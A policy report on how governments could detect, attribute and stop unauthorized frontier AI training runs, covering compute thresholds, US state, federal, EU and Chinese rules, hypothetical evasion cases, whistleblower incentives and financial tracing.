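# How governments could detect and stop unauthorized frontier AI training

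## What counts as an unauthorized training run and what it takes to enforce a rule against one

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. A developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, feeds it data, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. After thousands or millions of these updates, the weights determine how the model behaves. The largest runs, which the industry calls frontier runs, produce general-purpose systems that write software, answer questions and carry out research. Several governments now attach legal duties to models above a certain size, and in September 2026 two members of the US Congress proposed a pause on the largest, followed by a system of federal permits.

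An unauthorized training run is one that the law forbids, or one for which a required permit, declaration or filing is missing or false. Enforcing a rule against such runs requires finding them, starting with the hardware.

Ordinary processors are far too slow for frontier training, so developers use AI chips, which specialize in the repeated multiplication and addition that training consists of. They network hundreds or thousands of these chips into a cluster that works on one job. The connections matter as much as the chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that data-center chips can pass data to one another faster than gaming graphics cards can, and that a large run keeps them doing so for weeks or months.

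Analysts usually measure computing capacity against the H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Newer chips are faster, so analysts convert a mix of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 8,000 American homes.

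Many enforcement proposals start from chips because of that physical bulk. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but officials can count chips, track them and block their sale. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that a single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, so a government would need the cooperation of relatively few firms.

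### How big is 10^26?

Laws measure a training run's compute, the total computing work it involves, in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP per second is a different unit, which measures computing speed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, confuses the two by expanding the legal thresholds as operations "per second", which would make them limits on speed instead of total work.

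A compute threshold is the amount above which a legal duty begins. To see what one means in practice, take the H100's rated speed of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. No cluster sustains its rated speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Assume 40 percent utilization, a plausible figure for a well-run job. Then:

- one H100 performs 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP per second;
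- 10,000 of them perform about 3.96 × 10^18 FLOP per second;
- 10^26 FLOP therefore takes them about 2.53 × 10^7 seconds, or 293 days.

With 100,000 H100s the same run takes about 29 days. The table extends the sum to other numbers that appear in laws and proposals.

| Total compute | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | Where the number appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes | Lower EU threshold |
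| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours | Lowest ban in the treaty proposals |
| 10^25 FLOP | 293 days | 29 days | 2.9 days | Upper EU threshold; proposed US pause |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 293 days | 29 days | California and New York |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80 years | 8 years | 293 days | Highest ban in the treaty proposals |

These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Halving the utilization doubles every training time. Training on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, cuts the times roughly in half, and California's law counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Still, an official who knows how many chips a company has and how long they ran can set an upper limit on the size of any run it could have completed.

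The table also shows that a cluster can cross a threshold on total compute without any change to its hardware. A cluster of 10,000 H100s working on one model passes 10^25 FLOP after about a month and 10^26 after nearly ten months. A threshold on computing speed avoids this problem because it applies to the hardware whether or not anyone has started a run. Some proposals for international agreements use both kinds of threshold. In Koopmanschap and Barten's tabulation, Andrea Miotti and colleagues would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP, require licenses from 10^25, and also license any facility capable of 10^17 FLOP per second, which is only about 100 H100s at their rated speed. Anthony Aguirre's proposal has the same two limits on total compute but sets the speed threshold for licensing ten times higher. Aaron Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and start monitoring at 16 H100s.

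Legislators use these thresholds as a proxy for what a model can do. Compute tracks capability only loosely, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given capability. A fixed threshold will therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models. Lowering it to keep up would cover more ordinary computing, so enforcement would have to reach smaller clusters and more owners.

### What the law makes unauthorized in December 2026

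No jurisdiction appears to require a developer to get permission for a training run based on its size alone. Existing rules instead impose duties to notify, publish and file.

The European Union's AI Act places basic duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, and heavier duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, from 10^25 FLOP. CSIS notes that the European AI Office can also designate a smaller model for the heavier duties. A provider whose model crosses the upper threshold must notify the European Commission but does not need its consent before training.

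California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would exceed the threshold if its developer then used another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. A person becomes a "frontier developer" under the law by starting a run of that size, even before finishing it. However, the law does not require that person to get the state's permission before starting, and the public report on a new model is due only when the developer releases it.

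California's legislators anticipated some of the difficulty. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by January 2027 and every year after that. As part of each review, it must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

New York's RAISE Act started out quite different from SB 53, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which requires independent audits of developers' safety practices, something Dunne (2026) says no other American jurisdiction does. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An auditor in Illinois can find fault with a company's practices, but the audit is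 not a license to train. China does require companies to file before launch, but the requirement applies to generative AI services for the public, whatever the size of the training run behind them.

An unauthorized run today is almost always a paperwork violation. A developer may have failed to notify EU regulators or may have published a false statement in California. Either can bring penalties, but the training itself remains lawful. This limits what an enforcer can ask for, because the obvious remedy for a missing report is a court order to produce it, and the case for shutting down a cluster is much weaker.

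Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a federal bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 23, 2026. It would ban superintelligence outright and immediately pause work on "advanced" systems. The sponsors' summary defines these as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. It would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

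Around eighteen models exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, including three above 10^26, according to a CSIS count based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the department's secretary would be able to adjust the threshold as the technology advances, and would get complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure.

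The bill is not law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the then Republican-controlled Congress. Its chances improved in the November elections, when Democrats won a majority in the next Congress, but Wilkins found it unclear whether the party's moderates would support it.

Other federal proposals would require less. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would mandate federal testing of models above 10^26 operations, with fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance (Legisletter, *S. 2938*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft in September 2026 that would give the government that power. It would apply to releases, so a company could complete a training run before the government could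 intervene. Under the executive branch's program, which dates from June 2026, the government sees models before deployment only if the company volunteers.

An enforcer would therefore have to work mostly with laws that governments wrote for other purposes, chiefly export control and consumer protection. Export controls govern where chips go and who gets them, so a lawful American owner who keeps an H100 generally breaks no export rule, whatever they train on it. In June 2026 the US government applied an export-control directive to AI models when it barred non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but the directive covered access to models that Anthropic had already trained. Consumer-protection law covers what companies tell the public and sell to it, and a secret run might involve neither. Officials could adapt both bodies of law to cover training, though in some places they would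 need new legislation to do so.

### Five steps from suspicion to penalty

Enforcement has five parts: noticing an unauthorized run, attributing it to someone, proving the violation, stopping the run and punishing those responsible. A tool that does one of these well may be useless for the others.

Notice means that an authority gets a sign that a run is happening, such as a tip from an employee, a chip missing from its registered address, an odd cloud contract, or an unusually large power bill for a warehouse. If a company can finish a 10^26 run in 29 days, as calculated above, a quarterly report will usually arrive after the model has been trained.

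Attributing a run means tying it to a person or company that the law can reach. This is easy when a well-known lab owns the data center, but it can take months when the customer is a shell company renting from a reseller in another country.

To prove a violation, the enforcer must show that the chips were training a model, since the same hardware also runs chatbots and scientific simulations. Under a rule based on total compute, it must also show that the operations went into one model and exceeded the threshold. The enforcer does not have to prove the model's purpose under such a rule. Shavit observed that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime need the same hardware and differ, at most, in code and data. A prison sentence requires far more evidence than a civil fine.

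Enforcement is most useful before a training run ends. Shavit warned that once weights exist, people can copy them undetectably and use them on consumer hardware. Developers also save intermediate versions, so a run that officials interrupt at 90 percent leaves a model that may be nearly as capable as the finished one. An effective order to stop has to cover those saved copies as well as the chips.

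Punishment is the last step in enforcement, and it works mainly by deterring future offenders. Shavit's design assumes a violator who will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. A moderate penalty with a high chance of detection may deter such a violator more than a severe one it doesn't expect to face. The Sanders-Casar bill has severe penalties, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* calls "the corporate death penalty".

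The order can vary. A judge may freeze a cluster on weak evidence and hear the proof later, and an investigator may prove that a run took place long before learning who paid for it.

### Keeping every chip in view

The five steps describe how to handle a case but barely explain how a government would find one. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory address that problem in a July 2026 paper. They wrote with international treaties in mind, but their scheme fits a domestic law just as well. It starts from the principle that any hardware sufficient to break the rule must be under some form of control. Three tasks follow from that principle.

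Enforcing a rule against unauthorized training runs involves three tasks. The first is to keep new chips within controlled channels by tracking each one from the factory to a monitored site. The second is to find chips that are already outside the system. The third is to stop violations at monitored sites, where inspectors know about the hardware but still need to determine what it is running.

If no new chip can escape control, governments need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the rule takes effect. After that, the hidden stock will age and cannot be replenished. When subtler methods fail, officials can cut the power at a monitored site, and they can keep new chips under control by halting production, because only a handful of plants in the world can make them. They have no such last resort against hidden capacity, because they cannot shut down a site they have not found. Koopmanschap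 and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first task to fail as thresholds fall.

They sorted eight existing proposals into this scheme and found that most of the attention goes to monitored sites rather than the other two tasks. This is understandable, because inspections and tamper-proof cameras are easier to design for a known location. But it means the best-developed tools mostly suit developers who have already agreed to cooperate.

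The scheme has limits as a guide to law enforcement. It covers specialized AI chips but not consumer graphics cards. It considers only whether a measure is technically feasible, not whether there are legal or commercial obstacles. It also stops at detection, so it does not cover attributing a run to a defendant or punishing that defendant.

### Four test cases

How well a tool works depends on who is trying to evade it. Four hypothetical violators cover most of the range, and the sizes below assume the same 40 percent utilization as before.

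The undeclared job is a run by a known lab in its own data center. The lab has 100,000 H100s and files its paperwork for other models, but spends 29 days on a 10^26 FLOP run that it tells nobody about. Officials know the address, the owner and probably the number of chips, but they have no way to distinguish this job from the lawful work around it.

In a split rental, a company rents cloud capacity through several affiliates. Suppose five affiliates each rent 20,000 H100s for 29 days. Each uses about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of California's threshold, but the model they train together uses the full 10^26. The cloud providers know a lot about the machines but may know very little about who is behind the customers. If some of the capacity is abroad, a domestic regulator may have no direct power over the provider. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists renting in other jurisdictions as a known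 workaround.

The operator of the hidden facility has never reported it and has filled it with chips diverted from their declared buyers. The facility holds 10,000 H100s and draws about 10 megawatts. It would pass 10^25 FLOP in a month but would need most of a year to reach 10^26, which gives investigators time. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can still mostly detect a site of this size if nobody is trying to conceal it, but this operator is trying to conceal the facility.

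The scattered run splits the same 10,000 H100s across 100 sites, with 100 chips at each, joined by long-distance network links. Training one model across several sites is called distributed training. Each site draws about a tenth of a megawatt, no more than many commercial buildings. The run is slower because chips sit idle while data crosses the slow links. If utilization fell from 40 percent to 20, a 10^26 run would take about 585 days instead of 293, and a 10^25 run would take about 59.

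## Mandatory declarations, whistleblowers and financial records

A duty to declare training runs helps even against the four operators, because each would have to either lie in writing or break the law by staying silent. None of them would volunteer the truth about its run.

A law could require every company with more than 10,000 H100s to report each quarter which models it trained and how much compute each one used. Under US federal law, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime. If a lab left a training run out of its report, a prosecutor could therefore show that the signed report was false and that the signer knew it, rather than reconstruct the run from machine records and show that it crossed the threshold. An internal email about an unlisted model might provide most of that evidence.

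The numbers in a declaration must also be consistent with each other. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a 91-day quarter. If the lab lists jobs totaling 2.1 × 10^26, officials can ask it to account for the other 10^26. The lab might answer that the chips were running chatbots, or that utilization was only 27 percent. Either could be true, but the answer gives investigators another claim to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides verification into two tasks, confirming that declared computing was what its owner claimed and confirming that no undeclared computing took place. It adds that refusing to cooperate could itself count as a violation.

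### What developers have to report, and when

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers also had to disclose their cybersecurity and risk management practices, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The order covered planned runs as well as ongoing ones, so developers could have to report a run before it began.

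Owners of very large clusters also had to report them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, proposed a rule to implement the order. Rahman gives the cluster threshold as 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at their rated speed. The hidden facility in the third test case is a tenth of that size.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president collect information from companies about industrial capacity relevant to national defense. This avoided the need for a new law, but it also let the next president end the duty without asking Congress. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finalized its rule.

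The EU's reporting duty has a firmer legal basis. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises these models, within two weeks after a model reaches 10^25 FLOP or it becomes known that it will. Developers allocate chips well in advance, so they usually know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold. However, the act applies to companies that put models on the EU market, and it exempts research and development before that point. A company that trains a model elsewhere and keeps it for internal use might never have to notify the Commission.

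California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to announce a training run. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the closest regular filing is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, send these summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a secret run that goes smoothly doesn't count as one, because the term covers events such as deaths, injuries or a model deceiving its own developer in a dangerous way. The act's ban on false statements covers only those about catastrophic risk and compliance with the developer's own safety framework. Only large developers face the act's civil penalties, so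 a new company with little revenue could start a run of 10^26 operations and owe a public report at release, but face no fine under the act for skipping it.

New York comes closer to setting a condition on training. Under the RAISE Act section *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state from January 1, 2027 without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's name, addresses, contacts and major owners, and the developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the facts change. This is a registration rather than a license, because the section doesn't require companies to pass any test. It covers the developer rather than each training run, although the office that administers it can request more information and could perhaps ask about planned training.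 The office will publish a list of companies that have filed, so anyone with a tip about a developer can check whether it is listed.

The rest of the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* largely follows California's act. It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, and developers need the office's agreement to send their internal-use summaries less often than quarterly.

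| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Before or during training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Report on planned and ongoing runs | Safety test results |
| EU AI Act | In force | Notice within two weeks of knowing the model will reach 10^25 FLOP | Notice, if not already given; incident reports |
| SB 53 | In force | No notice of the run | Public report at release; internal-use summaries; incidents within 15 days |
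| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Disclosure statement for the company | Public report at release; internal-use summaries; incidents within 72 hours |

No federal statute appears to have overridden either state law by December 2026, though several proposals would. A House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte's later FRONTIER Act, from July, would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Senate draft that Stan reported on in September would also override state AI laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly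 conflicts with a federal contract. The contract exception could matter if a lab trains a model for a federal agency.

### Who can safely report a run

An unauthorized training run needs people to install the chips, pay the bills and monitor the training curves, and any of them could report it to the authorities. Whether they do depends partly on what they expect to happen to them afterward.

SB 53's special provisions strongly protect a small group of employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and may not use a contract to silence them. If one of them sues and shows that the report contributed to a firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have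 fired the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who files a report monthly updates.

A technician who notices an unlisted job falls outside that group and has to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower statute. Even for employees in the group, the act protects only reports of danger or of violations, and an unannounced run is not necessarily either. New York offers whistleblowers less protection because its final law omits safeguards that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

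The European AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025 that accepts anonymous tips about breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches. The directive covers contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees, so it is better suited to exposing a hidden cluster than California's definition is.

No federal statute specifically protects AI whistleblowers in the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect them in May 2025, and *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), from the U.S. House of Representatives, included a section against retaliation. Neither appears to have become law.

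The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which concerns chip smuggling, has gone further than the other bills. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a companion bill, and Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* gives the date as April 22. The Senate's version was still pending in the House on June 11, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), and does not appear to have become law since. If the House doesn't act before this Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

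The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, as passed, would pay between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected to people whose original information leads to a fine. They could report anonymously, though BIS might need their names before paying. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. The sponsors modeled the program on the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). Rahman credits the commission's program with recovering billions of dollars and proposes a similar one for unauthorized training.

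The bill's terms would work poorly for training runs. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible, but the lab in the first test case finishes in 29. Compliance staff and internal auditors are the people most likely to spot an invoice that doesn't fit, yet the bill generally denies them awards unless they first report internally and wait 120 days, with exceptions for obstruction and urgent financial harm. Awards may also be too small, because they depend on the fine the government collects. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would yield an award of at most $300,000, which may not tempt a senior researcher with valuable stock in the company.

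### Does one in a hundred suffice?

Suppose 200 people know enough to report an unauthorized training run, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of doing so. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13 percent, so the chance of at least one report is about 87 percent. The 1 percent is illustrative, and nobody has measured the real figure for AI workers.

The independence assumption matters at least as much. Colleagues share an employer, a culture and beliefs about whether the project is justified, so their decisions about reporting tend to be correlated. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the workforce is loyal, in which case each person has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting, and a 10 percent chance that it is disaffected, in which case each has a 9.1 percent chance. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance of any report falls to 26 percent,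 because most of the expected reports come from the disaffected workforce, where one would have been enough. The simple calculation overstates the chance of detection whenever the uncertainty is about something the whole staff shares.

The operator can also limit who knows. If 180 of the 200 people believe they are maintaining an ordinary commercial cluster, only 20 potential reporters remain. The chance of a report also depends on how long the project runs. At 1 percent per person per year, it is much lower over a month than over a year and a half.

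| Assumption | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 200 insiders, 1% each, independent | 87% |
| Only 20 of them understand the project | 18% |
| Workforce either loyal or disaffected, average still 1% | 26% |
| 200 insiders, 1% each per year, 29-day run | 15% |
| 200 insiders, 1% each per year, 585-day run | 96% |

The last two rows cover only the training run. Insiders could also report it earlier, during planning and installation. A former employee could still come forward years later, which would help with punishment but not with stopping the run. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to implement, but rate their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. Their caution also applies to the 87 percent figure, which is closer to a best case for a 1 percent reporting rate than to a forecast.

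### Following the money

Buying hardware leaves financial records even if no whistleblower comes forward. Rahman prices an H100 at $25,000 and roughly doubles that to cover servers and networking. On those figures, the hidden facility's 10,000 chips cost about $500 million to buy and install. Its operator had to raise that money, pay suppliers, and probably insure the equipment before training began. Purchase records can therefore alert governments months before the run starts.

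Electricity contracts also show where a site is, because a customer that wants 10 megawatts from the grid has to apply to a utility and give an address and the load it expects. Running at that load around the clock, the site would use about 88 gigawatt-hours a year. Together with purchase records, the contract and the bill show how much computing was possible and who paid for it, but not what the chips were computing.

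Forensic accountants connect such records across companies. They trace payments through shell companies to a common owner, or compare the chips on a firm's books with the power it buys. Rahman compares this with the policing of money laundering. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers break a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid a report. This practice, called structuring, is a crime even if the money was legally obtained. Banks must also report suspicious patterns below the limit. Rahman argues that a regulator could similarly audit organizations it suspects of buying computing hardware without disclosing it.

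The analogy works well for defining the offense but less well for detecting it. A training law could make it illegal to split purchases or rentals to stay under a threshold, so prosecutors would not have to prove what the chips were used for. But anti-money-laundering rules rely on banks, which have a standing duty to report, and American chip dealers, landlords and utilities have no comparable duty to flag possible AI training. An audit triggered by suspicion would therefore need another source for that suspicion. Rahman considers purchases on this scale easy to detect when private companies make them in market economies, but does not test that claim, and ordinary data-center construction now makes such purchases much harder to notice.

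### Which operators would get caught?

Mandatory declarations and whistleblowers work best against a lab that files declarations but leaves out a training run. The omission creates a false record, and many of the lab's staff would probably know about a project that occupied 100,000 chips. Financial records would reveal almost nothing in this case, because the lab bought the chips and the power lawfully.

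For the split rental, by contrast, financial records would be more useful than declarations or whistleblowers. Each affiliate can truthfully report compute equal to a fifth of California's threshold, and staff at the cloud providers have no reason to connect the five accounts. But at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, each affiliate would owe about $28 million for 29 days. Tracing that money to one parent company would be strong evidence of coordination, although investigators would still need proof that the five jobs trained one model.

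An operator hiding a facility would not declare it, so requiring declarations would only make failing to file an offense. Financial records are more promising because someone's accounts should show that the chips are no longer where the buyer said they would be. If diverting the chips broke export law, the Senate's reward program would also apply, and a warehouse technician could claim a share of the fine without knowing anything about AI training.

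Detection is harder to judge when the run is scattered across many sites. Rahman expects whistleblowing to work well here because installing and maintaining hardware at many locations takes more workers than running one data center. That holds only if the workers understand what they are part of, and a contractor who installs 100 chips in an office building may not. The purchases also look ordinary at about $5 million per site, and only the total across all 100 sites stands out. The operator's best protection is to keep workers and financial records from connecting the sites for 585 days, which is a long time to keep so many people from talking. A government could hide the same operation much more easily, and Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private evaders but weak against states.

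## China's filing system for algorithms and generative AI

China requires companies to file certain algorithms and AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and online content. Officials can test a generative AI service before launch and block its release until they are satisfied. This gives the state more control over developers than the reporting duties in California or the EU do, but it applies to services, not training runs.

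The system has two layers. Algorithm filing began in March 2022 with recommendation systems and is largely a formality. Generative AI filing grew out of the CAC's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023. It can involve several rounds of testing. A company that launches a chatbot usually goes through both.

### Algorithm filing

Recommendation algorithms choose which posts, videos or products a user sees. The 2022 rules cover providers whose services have "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization", official terms for services that can influence what large numbers of people think or do. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, translates the main provisions. Article 24 requires a provider to submit its name, the form of its service, the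 type of algorithm and a self-assessment report within 10 working days of starting the service, so the filing can come after launch. Article 27 separately requires a security assessment.

In January 2023 a second set of rules extended these duties to "deep synthesis", meaning technology that generates or alters text, images, audio and video. They apply to companies that supply the technology as well as to those that offer a service to users. Baidu therefore has two filings for its ERNIE model, one for its consumer app and website and one for the products it sells to businesses.

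As written, the Interim Measures only extend the same duties to generative AI. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing. *Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements for Generative AI Services* (Xie and Zhao, 2023) calls these the core regulatory requirements for such products. In practice, officials added a separate and much harder procedure for generative AI, and Chinese lawyers now speak of a dual filing system. One of these lawyers told Bit Wise that the practice had come first and that formal law might follow.

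### From application to filing number

Bit Wise reconstructed the newer procedure from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers described it as poorly formalized and constantly changing, so some details may be out of date.

The filing duty covers services for the public in mainland China that could influence opinion or mobilize people. In practice, that means nearly every public chatbot and image generator, including those offered through a programming interface (API). Industry insiders suggested that officials read the scope broadly and may include some products meant only for businesses. Foreign companies file too. Apple completed a filing in November 2026 that extends its AI service to tablets and laptops, according to a Yicai (2026) headline that appears alongside *133 More Generative AI Services Complete Filing in September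 and October*.

The company normally completes the algorithm filing and then applies to the CAC's office in its province. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether companies apply on their own initiative or wait for officials to ask them to. The application includes a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

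The company also creates test accounts so that officials can use the model before the public does. If officials object to its answers, the company fine-tunes the model and tries again. Some lawyers said the CAC had hired outside agencies to run these tests. It is unclear how much testing provincial offices do before they forward an application to the national CAC, and the amount may differ by province.

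A company that succeeds gets a filing number, which it has to display prominently in the app or on the product page along with the model's name. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate. One lawyer said a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and reapply, but some may keep doing this for a long time.

If a product only calls a filed model directly through an API, the local cyberspace office registers it through a simpler process than the national filing. This article calls these products "registered" and services that went through the full procedure "filed", as the CAC does in its counts.

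### Test questions and refusal rates

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, is the most detailed public guide to what a developer must prepare. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated it under the title *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek are among the organizations that helped draft it. Compliance is formally voluntary. However, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, which explains the 2024 draft, Bit Wise expected the standard to become binding in practice because applicants have to submit the documents it describes.

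The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, from subversion to pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover harm to other people's rights, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

Developers must start addressing these risks before training. They have to sample each proposed data source, such as a website, and reject it if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". After collecting the data, they must sample it again, filter it, and keep records of where it came from. Using personal information generally requires the consent of the people concerned.

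The developer must also write at least 2,000 questions that test the model's answers for the 31 risks, at least 500 more that the model should refuse, and at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and culture. The questions it should answer stop a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything sensitive. The standard's assessment methods set the following minimum samples and pass marks.

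| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risk questions | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Requests the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
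| Requests the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A model could pass with 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 risk questions. Provincial officials often want better results, according to NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services. It advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent.

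Bit Wise reports that developers are allowed to hire an outside agency to run these tests but almost never do, and that companies may be able to hide noncompliant training data from regulators. The official tests through pre-release accounts can expose a model that answers badly, but they probably can't reveal a forged record of where the data came from.

### 1,245 services and counting

The number of filed services has risen quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 new filings in 2025. Another 497 followed in the first ten months of 2026, based on the total in the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026).

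| Date | Filed services | Registered apps and functions |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The August figures come from Yicai's *124 More Generative AI Services Complete Filing in July and August* (2026). Registrations are now growing faster than filings, with 224 new registrations and 133 new filings in September and October. Neither number measures training runs. One company may file several services, and a filed service may depend on a small model that cost very little to train.

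About a quarter of the filed services are in Beijing, where the total had reached 325 by October 28, according to Qianlong's *Beijing Adds Six Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). Officials there said in February that giving companies individual guidance had cut the average filing time from four months to two, according to gmt8press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Other provinces may be slower, but the wait delays only a service's launch and not the training of its model.

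### Removals, suspensions and fines

Some of the first visible enforcement came through an app store. On July 31, 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering services related to ChatGPT. Xie and Zhao quote the operator as saying that the apps lacked the permits required by the deep-synthesis rules. App stores let regulators cut off many sellers through one company, but they don't help against a model that its developer never distributes.

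In July 2026, the CAC announced that the first phase of a much larger campaign, against abuses in AI applications, had dealt with more than 14,000 noncompliant AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (July 2026). The campaign covered AI applications broadly, so the 14,000 figure is not a count of unfiled models. Merits & Tree also reported that officials cracked down in February on false information spread without AI labels.

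The Interim Measures' own penalties are mild. The April 2023 draft included fines and termination of the offending service, but the final Article 21 dropped both, according to PwC's *Interim Measures for Generative AI Services Take Effect* (2023). Where no other law sets a penalty, officials first seek a correction and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the violation is serious.

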